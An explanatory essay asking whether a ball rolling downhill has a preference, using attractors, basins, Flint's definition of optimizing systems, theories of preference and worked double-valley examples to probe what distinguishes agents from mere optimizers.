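# Whether a Ball Rolling Downhill Has a Preference: Attractors, World Models and Agency

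## The question and the terms it needs

A ball released on a hillside rolls to the bottom and stops. If someone carries it back up, or kicks it sideways on its way down, it still ends at the bottom. People and animals also repeatedly reach the same place from different starting points, and we usually explain this by saying that they prefer to be there. Asking whether the ball has a preference is a way of asking which things that kind of explanation applies to. The question matters to philosophers and economists, who disagree about what a preference is, and to researchers in agent foundations, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) safety research that tries to define agents mathematically.

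The first question is whether the ball prefers the bottom in the way a person prefers one place to another, or whether a preference requires something that balls lack, such as a model of the world. The second is whether the preference, if anything on the hillside has it, belongs to the ball or to the whole arrangement of ball, slope and gravity. The second question arises because the ball's tendency to roll depends on the slope, and the same ball stays where it is on a level table.

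A walker on the same hill leaves a car park near the top to catch a bus in the village below. If someone drives her back up, she walks down again. An observer far enough away to see only two moving dots could not easily tell her from the ball.

### States, attractors and boundaries

Much of the vocabulary comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how things change over time under a fixed rule. The *state space* is the set of all configurations a system could be in. For a pendulum, it contains every combination of angle and speed. The online notebook *Dynamical Systems (Including Chaos)* gives the simplest way to construct a dynamical system, which is to take any space of points and add a rule that assigns each point a next point. The rule may assign two points the same next point, so different starting points can lead to the same end.

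An *attractor* is a state, or set of states, towards which a system moves and to which it returns after small disturbances. For a pendulum with friction, the attractor is hanging straight down at rest. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up there, like the land that drains into one river. If *f* is the rule that gives the system's next state, and *fᵗ*(*x*) is the state *t* steps after *x*, then the basin of an attractor *A* contains every *x* for which the distance from *fᵗ*(*x*) to *A* shrinks to zero as *t* grows. This definition needs some notion of nearness between states. Alex Altair, an independent researcher in agent foundations, writes in *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* that anyone who defines optimization by attractors has to use a topological system, where convergence makes sense.

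A *perturbation* is an outside disturbance that moves a system to another state, such as a push that moves the pendulum aside. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses these ideas to define an optimizing system roughly as one that reaches a few target states from a broad basin despite perturbations.

The other terms are about agents. A *world model* is something in a system that carries information about how its surroundings behave and can be used to predict the results of actions. A car's navigation computer has one in its stored map, which it uses to work out how long a road will take before the car turns onto it. An *agent* is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of ends, as a beaver does when it dams a stream. The *system boundary* is the line an observer draws between the agent and its environment. For a scuba diver, the line could follow the skin or include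 the air tank. The mathematics of the pendulum does not supply such a line. Altair notes that the standard types of dynamical system, as usually defined, are not "open" or "interactive", so a researcher has to modify them before an agent can act on them.

### Three senses of "preference"

As a starting definition, a preference is a ranking of alternatives that guides what a system does. The ranking part is easy to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the usual conditions. Strict preference is asymmetric, meaning that whoever prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A. Most writers add completeness, which means that of any two alternatives, one is at least as good as the other. Many also add transitivity, which means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

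Ranking every point on the hillside by height, with lower ground first, meets all of these conditions. People's preferences often don't. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, there are 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between every cup and its neighbour but clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the sweetest, so transitivity fails. The philosopher Donald Davidson defended transitivity by comparing preference with length. But planks can be perfectly ordered by length without having any preferences, so any difference between the ball and the walker has to lie in how a ranking guides behaviour.

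Opinions vary widely on what a preference is. Kevin Mulligan, in *Is preference primitive?*, asks whether it is a mental state, a disposition, an act or episode, a theoretical construct or a purely behavioural phenomenon. The question about the ball only requires distinguishing between a tendency, a pattern of choice and a state of mind.

On the loosest reading of "preference", a system prefers whatever states it tends to move towards. Chemists talk this way when they say a molecule prefers one shape to another. The ball then has a preference by definition, and so does a cup of coffee that cools to room temperature. This reading is clear and easy to apply, but it excludes very few systems.

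In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter definition of preferences, based on choice without any reference to mental states. On this definition, to prefer tea to coffee is to take the tea when both are on offer. The choices also have to be consistent. Francesco Guala explains in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* that Samuelson's main restriction was that a person who selects one batch of goods over another does not at the same time select the second over the first.

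The ball does badly by this standard. Suppose there are two hollows at the foot of the hill, one deep and one shallow, with a ridge between them. Near the ridge, moving the release point by a hand's breadth can change which hollow the ball ends in. If both hollows count as options every time, the ball "selects" the deep one on some releases and the shallow one on others, which gives no ranking. If only the hollow it can reach counts as an option, it never has a choice. Ranking the hollows by height also fails, because a ball in the shallow hollow stays there even with lower ground a metre away. The ranking could vary with the point of release, but then it would add nothing to a map of which release points lead to which hollow.

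The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy itself gives a mental account of preferences, treating them as an agent's subjective comparative evaluations. On this reading, the agent ranks alternatives it can represent, including ones that nobody is offering. A textbook chapter, *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of Marty, who may have preferred that Hillary Clinton win the presidency in 2008, or that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. He can choose neither, so it is hard to define these preferences by his choices. Most economists never fully adopted Samuelson's view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, and a psychological reading now seems to be dominant. The ball has no preference in this sense, because nothing in it represents the bottom of the hill or any other place it might have gone.

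### How much of the dispute is about a word

The ball therefore has a preference if "preference" means a tendency, no consistent preference if it means a pattern of choice, and no preference if it means a state of mind. Two people who agree on every fact about the hill can still give different answers because they use the word differently. To that extent their dispute is verbal, and either could end it by choosing another word.

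Guala calls the economists' dispute over behavioural and mental preferences "only partly terminological", and the same is true of the question about the ball. Whatever words we use, we still have to ask whether the same explanation covers the ball and the person.

One of Guala's examples shows why it might not. Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there too, because he likes it better and believes that both are open. The two men make the same choice despite opposite preferences, because choices also depend on beliefs. If Tony learns that Vesuvio is open, he will go there instead, although his preference hasn't changed. The walker is like Tony, and unlike a ball, in that a message can change her course. A text about a cancelled bus can make her turn round halfway down, although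 nobody has touched her or the slope.

Guala proposes that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that very different mechanisms can underlie them. He compares the concept with "force" in physics, which also covers several kinds. His view is closer to the tendency reading than it may look, since a disposition is a kind of tendency and Guala extends the concept to committees, which have no human psychology of their own. By this standard the ball has no preference because it has no beliefs for its disposition to depend on, not because of what it is made of.

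William James drew a related contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that appears in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. He wrote that Romeo wants Juliet as iron filings want a magnet. But if a card blocks the filings, they keep pressing against it, whereas if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon finds a way over or around it. The filings follow a fixed path, which may or may not reach the magnet depending on accident, while Romeo has a fixed end that he can reach by any number of paths. James used "want" for both, so his contrast does not depend on how one defines the word.

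One could object that the walker is a physical system too, and that a state space large enough to include her brain states might well have its own attractors and basins. The text message would then be one more perturbation. This may be right, but the walker and the ball still differ under this larger description. To predict from it that the walker will turn round, one has to find the part of her state that carries information about buses, and the ball's state has no such part. It is harder to say whether this is a difference of kind or only of degree. A ball and a person are too far apart to settle that question, so cases in between are more useful.

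### The ball as a test case

The ball is a regular example in agent foundations. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) describes the field as a search for a mathematical formulation of what it means for something to be an agent. He hopes it will do for powerful AI systems what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies, and so help people build such systems safely. In his rough sketch, an agent does "something like" maximizing a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better), and has something like a world model and a boundary that inputs and outputs cross. Part of the research is to work out exactly what these phrases mean.

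Altair keeps a collection of examples to try his ideas on:

- numerical optimization, in which a computer improves a number step by step
- a ball rolling down a hill
- a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, compared with an open bottle that lets it spill
- an ideal gas at thermal equilibrium
- biological evolution
- humans
- AIs, existing or hypothetical
- oracle AIs, which only answer questions
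- the entire universe

Some of these are puzzling, but older theories explain others well, and Altair wants those to remain well explained under a new framework. Mechanics already explains the ball, so a theory of agents has to preserve that explanation while also making clear how to classify the ball.

Whether a ball in a hollow is an agent depends on the definition of agency. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025) lists and rejects five current definitions: agents as entities capable of thinking, as intelligent entities, as loops of observation and action, as systems with a state that recovers from perturbation, and as utility maximizers. The ball is an agent if recovery from perturbation is enough, but not if an agent has to think. Under the utility definition, the answer depends on who writes the utility function, because anyone can assign higher numbers to lower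 ground.

Some people expect little from such tests. A reader who replied to Altair's agenda argued that any system one can pick out from its environment, even a rock or a molecule, could count as an optimiser, and that systems complex enough to be interesting will never fall into sharply defined classes. Altair writes in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025) that the field's methods are almost exclusively mathematical and that he finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his work. One reply objected that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that a theory of agents ought to be tested against the humans and AI models that already exist. The objection seems fair, because the ball can be used to show that a definition includes too much, but not that it fits people.

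### What to ask of each case

An open problem on Altair's agenda suggests a better use for examples. He suspects that an optimizing process that succeeds in a wide range of worlds would have to be more like an agent, building a model of which world it is in and choosing its actions accordingly. He wants a proof, but in the meantime one can take a system that reliably reaches some end, change something, and see whether it still gets there.

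One can change the target. If a friend calls the walker to say that they will meet at the summit instead, she turns uphill with the same legs and the same map, whereas somebody would have to rebuild the hill to send the ball there. One can also block the route. A fence straight across the slope stops the ball, while the walker looks for a gate. Changing the surroundings reveals even more. If a flood has carried off the footbridge overnight, a walker who hears about it at breakfast takes the road without first trying the river crossing. A creature without a world model might also end up on the road, but only after trying the old way, and an observer can look for that difference.

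The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. If the boundary encloses only the ball, nothing inside it sets a direction of travel. If it also encloses the hill and the Earth's gravity, it includes the pull towards the bottom, and some would say that the three together have the preference. The walker seems an easier case, since she still wants to catch the bus when she is nowhere near the hill. But her preferred route down may depend on the timetable in her pocket and the signposts along the path, and an observer has to decide whether those are part of the agent.

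## A ball in a valley: what an attractor has and what it lacks

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint gives a ball in a valley as an example of an optimizing system. By his definition, such a system tends to move from anywhere in its basin of attraction towards one of a smaller set of target configurations, and it keeps this tendency, with the same targets, when something perturbs it on the way. The system is everything involved, including the valley as well as the ball. Flint does not first divide it into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

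The ball's basin contains every spot in the valley where someone could put it, and the targets are the low points. A shove that changes the ball's position or speed does not stop it from reaching one of them, but other changes do, such as reshaping it into a cube. Flint says the ball shows a weak degree of optimization because it can withstand only a few kinds of disturbance.

Flint then adds a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball on its own, but a sufficiently intelligent robot would lift it over. The valley, ball and robot together can recover from more kinds of disturbance, so Flint calls them a stronger optimizing system. This system is also fragile in ways that the ball alone is not. Flipping a single bit in the robot's memory may disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change would keep the ball from rolling. Reversing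 one sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, and no change that small would send the ball uphill without the robot. Flint sees a continuous gradient of robustness between the two systems, with no sharp line between optimizing and not optimizing.

The ball in the valley gets back on course after a disturbance, and the definition excludes things that don't. If someone moves one billiard ball a few inches while the others are bouncing around the table, the balls will probably come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite that gets a nudge stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't bring back a molecule that is already outside.

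### What readers objected to

One reviewer of Flint's essay pointed out that he had restated the definition of an attractor. The clause about perturbations adds nothing, because a basin is defined as the set of points from which the ball will reach the target, so a ball that is still in the basin after a push will still reach it. Flint acknowledges the connection to attractors, so the reviewer's objection is mainly about novelty.

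The same reviewer's more serious complaint was that the definition leaves out learning. On this view, an agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which world it is in. The ball learns nothing on the way down, although it resembles such an agent in finding a low point in whatever valley we put it. If it rolls into a shallow hollow the first time we release it from some spot, it will do the same every time we release it from there.

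Another reader asked whether a metal bar is an optimizer. If someone heats one end of a bar and then leaves it alone, the heat spreads until the temperature is even throughout. That even temperature is the target, and the basin contains every pattern of temperatures that doesn't vaporize the bar. The bar even seems more robust than a computer running an AI agent, because it still conducts heat after losing a sliver of metal, while losing a tiny part might disable the computer.

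Flint concludes that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. It is moving towards maximum disorder, but nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to that state, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin. The same argument could apply to the bar, since the great majority of the ways to share out heat among its atoms give a uniform temperature. But if we describe the bar by its temperature at each point, uniform patterns are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The bar is therefore an optimizing system under this description, but barely one when described by its atoms.

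The same problem affects the ball, which stops because friction turns its motion into heat. If we describe the ball only by its position and speed, we leave out that heat, and the bottom of the valley is an attractor. If we describe every atom of the ball, the ground and the air, there are vastly more arrangements with the ball at the bottom and the ground slightly warmer than with the ball near the top. The target then takes up almost the whole basin, as it does for the universe. This is awkward for Flint, who wants to analyse complete physical systems, because the ball has an attractor only under the coarse description. That is still the description anyone studying the ball's motion would use.

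An observer can also inflate a system's score by adding irrelevant parts to its description. Suppose a system has 100 possible states and always ends in the same one. If the observer adds ten switches to the description, each of which turns off at the next step whatever its setting, there are 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 possible states. The system still ends in just one of them, so it looks like a much more powerful optimizer. The reader who raised this kind of case suggested always using the simplest description, but doubted that all observers would agree on which one that was.

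Whether a system counts as optimizing also depends on the choice of target. Flint denies that a satellite is an optimizing system because it does not return to its old orbit after a nudge. Another critic replied that drag from the upper atmosphere slowly brings a satellite down, so it tends towards becoming burnt debris on the Earth's surface, much as a ball tends towards the bottom of a valley. The definition does not require anyone to want the target, so this end state can count as one even though most of us would not think of it that way.

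Flint accepted much of this. When a reader asked about a black hole that swallows the matter around it, he agreed that it qualified under his definition and compared it to a ball rolling down a hill. He wrote that his definition is not yet a very good definition of agency, because neither the black hole nor the ball seems alive or agentic.

Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, takes a similar position in *Defining optimization*. The group writes that researchers have no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and that most attempts at one would include any system moving towards an attractor. It accepts that attractors are optimizers, but considers them boring ones and agents the more interesting class. By contrast, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen denies that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed.

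Dovetail's *Optimization* says that agents are "trying" to make changes, unlike a ball that rolls into a valley. That sounds right, but "trying" is no clearer than "preferring", so we still need to know what an agent has that the ball does not.

### Two valleys of different depths

A ball with two valleys to choose from makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that the height of the ground at position *x* is

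*V*(*x*) = *x*⁴/4 − *x*²/2 − 0.1*x*.

The slope at *x* is then *V*′(*x*) = *x*³ − *x* − 0.1. It is zero at the bottoms of the two valleys and at the top of the rim between them.

| Place | Position *x* | Height *V*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the shallower valley | −0.95 | −0.153 |
| Release point | −0.50 | −0.059 |
| Top of the rim | −0.10 | 0.005 |
| Bottom of the deeper valley | 1.05 | −0.352 |

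Suppose also that the ball is heavily damped, as if it were rolling through syrup, so that it never builds up speed. In suitable units, its velocity is the slope with the sign reversed, d*x*/d*t* = −*V*′(*x*). At the release point the slope is −0.125 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.275. The ground there rises to the right, so the ball moves left. It slows as the ground flattens and settles at −0.95 in the shallower valley.

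If the ball preferred lower ground, we would expect it to end up in the deeper valley. To get there, it needed to climb only 0.064 to the rim, and it could then have descended 0.357. Instead, it descended 0.093 into the shallower valley.

If a digger made the right-hand valley a thousand times deeper and left everything to the left of the rim alone, the ball would follow exactly the same path, because its velocity depends only on the slope where it is. A walker who dislikes climbing will still go over a low ridge if there is enough to gain. This difference counts against the idea that the ball prefers lower ground but dislikes climbing even more.

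The ball can stay in its valley without damping, but only if the ground is still. Random shaking will occasionally knock it over the rim. If the shaking is gentle, the ball will spend most of its time in the deeper valley in the long run, because it needs a harder kick to get out of there. Anyone who equates preferences with tendencies can fairly say that the shaken ball prefers the deeper valley, but that valley has no effect on the ball until a kick has carried it over the rim.

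A computer program can follow the same rule. Flint's example calculates the square root of two by gradient descent, taking repeated small steps down the slope of the function (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* is the square root of two. At a first guess of 1, the slope is −4, and with a step size of 0.001 the next guess is 1.004. Flint points out that someone can overwrite the current guess while the program is running and still get the right answer, which is not true of most software.

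But this holds only within limits, because the function has a second valley, just as deep, at minus the square root of two. If someone overwrites the guess with −1, the program goes there instead. A mathematician who wanted the positive root would notice the mistake, but the program only calculates slopes, and the slope is zero at the bottom of both valleys.

James gives an example much like the two valleys in *The Principles of Psychology*, next to the one about Romeo and the iron filings. Air bubbles rise through a pail of water to the surface. If someone holds an upturned jar full of water over them, they get stuck under its base, although they could escape by going down a little and around the rim. A frog in the same place also swims straight up at first, but when it meets the glass, it explores until it finds its way down and out.

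The bubbles would have to move away from the air to reach it, just as the ball would have to climb to get lower. Romeo does something similar when he leaves the spot nearest to Juliet to look for a way over the wall. James considers pursuing an end and choosing the means to it the mark of a mind. The frog meets this test and the ball does not, although the frog may have no model of the jar and may only be trying one direction after another.

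### Every path maximizes something

Any behavior maximizes some utility function, so we can't show that the ball has a preference by saying it wanted to be at −0.95 rather than on low ground. Let *h*\* be the history that actually happened, and let *U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*\* and *U*(*h*) = 0 for every other history. Then what happened has the highest possible utility, whatever it was. A falling leaf maximizes a function of this kind, and so does a rock that stays where it is.

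This is the triviality problem. *Defining optimization* notes that it also arises for choices, since any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. The existence of such a function is therefore no evidence of a preference. Dovetail does not think this seriously threatens attempts to define optimization, but expects a good definition to clear it up.

An obvious remedy is to require one function to cover many histories, including those in which somebody interferes. Flint's definition does this by requiring the system to reach the same targets from many starting points and after perturbations. Some readers wanted him to replace the targets with a ranking of all states, partly because a person who wants to travel as fast as possible has no final state to reach. Flint replied that someone could then always invent a ranking that made a system count as optimizing. He considered allowing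 only rankings that one can state briefly, or more briefly than any competing explanation, but called this approach "quite dicey".

The ball meets this stricter demand quite well. As it moves, its height changes at the rate *V*′(*x*) × d*x*/d*t* = −(*V*′(*x*))², which is never positive. So the ball never gains height, wherever we release it, and the short formula for *V* covers every path it can take. *V* also predicts what the ball will do next time, and nobody had to invent it after watching the ball.

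This would be enough for Dovetail, which defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. If the states have probabilities, Dovetail can also measure the change in bits. For example, if all positions in a valley are equally likely, a ball that rolls from the highest point into the lowest sixty-fourth of positions gains 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64.

But a system can move up an ordering without reaching the top. The ball released at −0.5 moves steadily to lower ground, then stops even though there is much lower ground elsewhere.

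### Energy and action

Dovetail's definition also needs someone to supply the ordering. One reply is that physicists already have, since a ball's states can be ordered by energy, and they did not invent the concept of energy to make balls seem to have preferences. In the "Intentions" section of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, notes that the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert showed that one can predict a rolling ball perfectly by describing it as a machine whose goal is to reduce its own energy.

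Energy is a better candidate than a function invented after the event, but the ball's motion does not show that energy is how the ball ranks places. If we add 10 to the height function *V* everywhere to the right of the rim, every ball still moves from higher values to lower ones, because no ball crosses the rim unless something pushes it. Yet the new function ranks the shallow valley far above the deep one. Both functions fit the ball's own movements equally well, so we cannot infer from them which valley it prefers.

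A physicist has good reasons to use the original *V*, which gives the true heights and lets us calculate how hard a push the ball needs to get over the rim. These reasons support *V* as a description of the hill, but they don't show that the ball would rather be in the deeper valley.

Physics offers another candidate, called the action. For a ball without friction, one takes its kinetic energy minus its potential energy at each moment and adds this up over the whole journey:

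*S* = ∫ (½*mv*² − *mgh*) d*t*,

where *m* is the ball's mass, *v* its speed, *g* the strength of gravity and *h* its height. Now consider all the ways of getting from one given place to another in a given time. The ball follows a path on which the action is stationary, which means that very slight changes to the path leave *S* almost exactly the same. People often call this the principle of least action, and the name makes it sound as if the ball compared all the routes and took the cheapest.

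The principle of least action has a misleading name, because the action is not always least. If a ball swings back and forth in a smooth bowl-shaped valley, its path has the least action only over stretches shorter than one swing from side to side. Over longer stretches, some nearby paths have less action. The usual form of the principle also leaves out friction, without which the ball would never come to rest at the bottom.

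A more basic difficulty is that the principle compares only paths that end in the same place at the same time, so we have to specify the end point before we can use it. A preference for the bottom of the hill would require comparing ending there with ending somewhere else, which the principle does not do.

In an online argument about whether planets want anything, one participant made the same point, objecting that physicists can describe the same motion by several equivalent principles and that nothing singles out one of them as a preference. In this view, saying that a planet wants to minimize its action is as arbitrary as saying that it wants to be a whale. Such principles also apply to human bodies regardless of what people prefer, so a woman's body obeys the same mechanics whether she reaches for tea or coffee.

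Another participant answered that people and planets are equally subject to physics. If everything a person does is physically determined, it seems unfair to say that she could have acted otherwise but the planet could not. This challenge is reasonable, but we can answer it without claiming that people escape physics. People can want things that are currently impossible, and those wants affect what they do when the situation changes. A prisoner who wants to leave a locked cell will cross the room when someone opens the door.

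Suppose a digger cuts a channel through the rim to the deeper valley, starting a short way up the slope from where the ball is resting. The ball stays where it is. It would leave only if the digging reached the ball and tilted the ground under it.

### Choosing between gambles

The prisoner may also have to decide whether an escape is worth the risk, which requires more than an order of preference. Suppose someone ranks five outcomes from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action gives her a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives her a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. Her ranking alone does not determine which action she should take.

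To decide, she needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose A, B, C and D are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first action then has an expected utility, or average value weighted by the chances, of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4. If E is worth 4, the second action has the same expected utility, 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If E is worth 5, the second action is better, and if E is worth 3.5, it is worse, even though the order of the five outcomes is the same in all three cases.

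One suggestion in agent foundations is that the core difference between an agent and a mere optimizer is that an agent weighs how likely different outcomes are. It has to, because it often does not know exactly what its actions will lead to. Gradient descent doesn't weigh chances and just takes the next step downhill. Natural selection doesn't weigh them either, since mutations occur at random and some of the organisms that carry them die.

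We can check this for the ball with a gamble. Suppose two chutes lead away from where it is resting, and each ends in a spinning gate that throws the ball into either the deep valley or the shallow one. The ball rolls down the chute that is steeper at the entrance. If we reset the gates so that the steeper chute leads to the deep valley one time in a hundred instead of ninety-nine times, the ball still rolls down the same chute. A person who wanted to get to the deep valley and knew about the change would switch.

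We also couldn't work out the ball's attitude to gambles from the way it rolls. Any function that always rises with height, such as *e*ⱽ, falls along all the same paths as *V*. But the two functions give different sizes to the gaps between heights, so they can rank the same two gambles differently, and the ball's motion doesn't show which function to use.

Some doubt that choices between gambles should be the test of agency. One reply was that a system facing two actions with uncertain outcomes needs only to produce some action, which it could do by picking one at random. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. Their theorem does not define agency by those conditions, and someone who reasons badly about probabilities can still prefer tea to coffee. It seems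 safer to say that agents who act under uncertainty need some way of ranking gambles. The ball has no way of ranking them, because the odds don't affect what it does.

### Minsky's watcher

In *Intentions*, Minsky observes that a ball rolling down a slope seems to try to get round the obstacles in its way. Someone who didn't know about gravity might think the ball had the goal of moving down. Minsky argues that this impression of intention exists only in the mind of the person watching.

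Minsky compares the ball with Builder, a program that builds towers out of blocks. If someone takes its blocks away, Builder reaches out and takes them back, and if someone knocks its tower down, Builder puts it up again. It gets past more complicated obstacles than the ball does, so it looks cleverer. But he thinks the two are not so different once we know how Builder works, because it only keeps finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks.

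Minsky concludes that a goal requires both persistence and some image or description of the desired state. Before agreeing that Builder wants a tower, we would have to make sure that it contains something like a description of a tower. Minsky calls a machine a difference-engine if it represents some outcome and has a mechanism that makes it persist until it achieves that outcome.

He does not think that this settles whether such a machine "really" wants anything. He argues that anyone who asks this is looking for a distinction that exists only in some observer's mind. He bases his case partly on D'Alembert's way of predicting the ball, which shows that we can describe even a passive object as having a goal. He says we should talk about goals where it simplifies our descriptions, without feeling forced to decide whether machines truly have them.

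Minsky may be right that nothing forces us to use the word "want", but his test does not depend on the watcher. Two people who disagree about what Builder wants could settle whether it contains a description of a tower by examining its code. By contrast, the energy that D'Alembert's ball is supposed to be reducing is represented in the physicist's equations and not inside the ball, so we would have to survey the hill to find out where the ball will come to rest.

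## Ball, hill and gravity: which part holds the preference

If we have to survey the hill to find out where the ball will stop, the ball can hardly have a preference for that place by itself. One participant in the online discussion of Altair's agenda accepts this and divides the preference among the ball, the hill and gravity, in a thought experiment that leaves out friction and inertia.

The participant counts a ball's roundness as the ball's own preference for certain mechanical interactions, mainly rolling. The ball and gravity together have a preference for rolling downhill. Only the ball, gravity and the hill together have a preference for one particular place, the bottom of that hill. On this view, each combination has a different preference, so we don't have to choose either the ball or the whole arrangement as the one that holds it.

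### Overlapping systems

These claims are part of a framework about what the participant calls outcome influencing systems. Such a system is, roughly, anything that makes some outcomes more likely than others. It has preferences, and it has capabilities such as skills, knowledge and access to resources.

Outcome-influencing systems can overlap. An employee, her team and her company are all such systems, and they may prefer different things. The company may be trying to eliminate her job while she helps it do so in return for her salary. In an unhappy romance, both partners might be better off apart, yet the relationship continues as if it preferred them to suffer. Similarly, the ball can be part of several systems without sharing all their preferences.

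The framework is broad enough to include the bottle cap that Flint's definition excludes, since water is more likely to stay in a bottle with a cap on. The participant says that in some sense the cap wants to keep the water in. They find this breadth a little frustrating, but would rather start with a broad category and then study the differences between the things in it.

They also claim that the ball's preferences are the same kind of thing as human preferences, while using "preference" as a technical term in their theory. A theorist can define a term in any way, but showing that the definition captures what matters about human preferences takes a further argument. A person's preferences do make some outcomes more likely, so they may well fit the definition. But even if both have preferences in the technical sense, a person can also respond to a change in the odds or to news of a cancelled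 bus, and the ball can't.

The participant is most puzzled by how to separate the ball and gravity's preference for rolling downhill from their capability to do it. The two are easy to separate in a person. A walker who breaks her ankle still wants to catch the bus, even if she can't walk to it. With the ball and gravity, the participant thinks preference and capability are nearly the same thing. If we file the ball into a cube, it can no longer roll, and nothing remains that we could call an unfulfilled preference for rolling.

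The participant suggests that the separation appears in more "symbolic" mechanisms, where changing one small part makes a big difference to behaviour without changing the larger parts. They leave open whether the shape of a door key is mechanical or symbolic. Its notches work mechanically, by lifting the pins in the lock to the heights at which the cylinder can turn, but a locksmith could also write the notches down as a row of numbers and cut a different row to open a different door. The participant would like to find a similar separation inside neural networks, although a formal result shows that behaviour alone cannot separate preference from capability, even in people.

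### Changing one part at a time

We can check how well the participant has divided up the preference by changing one part at a time. This test is an added illustration and not part of the original argument. A ball of mass *m* at position *x* has the gravitational energy

*E*(*x*) = *mgh*(*x*),

where *g* is the strength of gravity and *h*(*x*) is the height of the ground. Let *h* be the ground with two valleys from the earlier example, and suppose again that the ball moves slowly, as if through syrup, towards lower energy. To keep it from falling off the ground when gravity changes direction, we can put it in a glass tube that follows the same curve. The ball starts at −0.50 each time.

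| Change | Where the ball ends |
|---|---|
| None | −0.95, in the shallower valley |
| Double the ball's mass | −0.95, but sooner |
| Shift the ground 3 units to the right | 2.05, in the shallower valley's new position |
| Reverse gravity | −0.10, at the top of the rim |
| Switch gravity off | −0.50, where it started |
| Replace the ball with a block that sticks on slopes below 0.1 | −0.88, short of the bottom |
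| Replace the ball with a block that sticks on slopes below 0.3 | −0.50, where it started |

The hill determines where the high and low points are. The sign of *g* determines whether the ball heads for the low points or the high ones, and the ball's shape and friction determine whether it gets there. This partly supports the participant, since the location of those points does come from the hill.

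The other two claims are weaker. A ball slides without turning on a perfectly slippery slope, so roundness leads to rolling only if the ground has some grip. The ball and gravity alone don't determine that the motion is downhill. If we fill the tube with water and replace the ball with an air bubble, the bubble rises to the rim, just as the ball did when we reversed gravity. A heavy ball sinks because it is denser than the air or water around it, so a preference for "downhill" would have to belong to the ball, gravity and the surrounding fluid together.

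How much each part seems to contribute depends on the order in which we add them. Suppose a ball starts at rest on a flat floor in a weightless room. If we add the hill first, the ball stays still until we add gravity, so gravity seems responsible for all of the movement. If we add gravity first, the ball stays still until we add the hill, so the hill seems responsible.

The order matters because the formula multiplies *g* by *h*. Turning the hill upside down therefore has the same effect on the energy as reversing gravity, and doubling every height has the same effect as doubling the strength of gravity. Splitting the credit equally would make each part's share depend on how we counted the parts. The ball, the hill and gravity would get a third each, but if we counted the hill's shape and surface separately, each of the four parts would get a quarter.

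So the test shows what would happen if we changed each part, but it doesn't establish a unique way to divide the preference among them. Anyone who places the preference in one part needs some other reason for choosing that part.

### Moving the ball to another hill

One such reason might be that an agent takes its preferences along when it moves. As another added illustration, suppose we carry the ball to a hill whose height is (*x* − 3)²/2. Released at −0.50, the ball rolled left to −0.95 on the first hill, but on the new one it rolls right, towards 3. It still goes downhill, though it wouldn't on a space station, and its movement has nothing to do with where it used to end up.

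If we put the walker down in a strange town, she still wants to get to her village. She may ask the way to the station and buy a ticket, although nothing around her slopes towards the village. One might conclude that a preference belongs to an agent only if the agent keeps it when its surroundings change.

But many human preferences seem to change when a person goes somewhere else. A driver prefers the left side of the road in Britain and the right side in France. We could say that she keeps a more general preference in both countries, for driving on the same side as everyone else. We could also say this kind of thing about the ball, which has lost its old resting place but still tends to roll downhill. Almost anything keeps a tendency when its surroundings change if we describe the tendency generally enough. Some economists also hold that a person's preferences depend partly on her surroundings.

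It therefore helps to ask whether something can carry a *particular* target with it. Sea turtles, which McShea (2023) uses for another purpose in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, are a good example. Baby turtles appear to imprint on the Earth's magnetic field at the beach where they hatch. As adults they use the field to return there to breed, often from hundreds of miles away, and they correct their course if a current drags them off it. A turtle would be lost without the magnetic field, but it also carries something that picks out one beach. Two turtles from different beaches can therefore start from the same patch of sea and swim in different directions, whereas two identical balls released at the same spot on the same hill go to the same place, wherever they have been before.

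This kind of portability is good evidence that something inside the turtle helps determine its target. But not every preference has to be portable, because someone may want to finish the jigsaw puzzle in front of her and never think of it again after leaving the room.

### Where the observer draws the line

Flint treats the ball and the valley as one system, so he doesn't have to decide which of them holds the preference. This seems right for the ball, since the test above gave us no good way to separate the two. It is less satisfying when he adds the robot that carries the ball over barriers, because most of us would say that the robot has the goal, if anything does, and his definition alone gives us no way to say so. Flint's remark that one reversed sign in the robot's code could send the ball uphill is more helpful, because we can use it to identify which part to examine.

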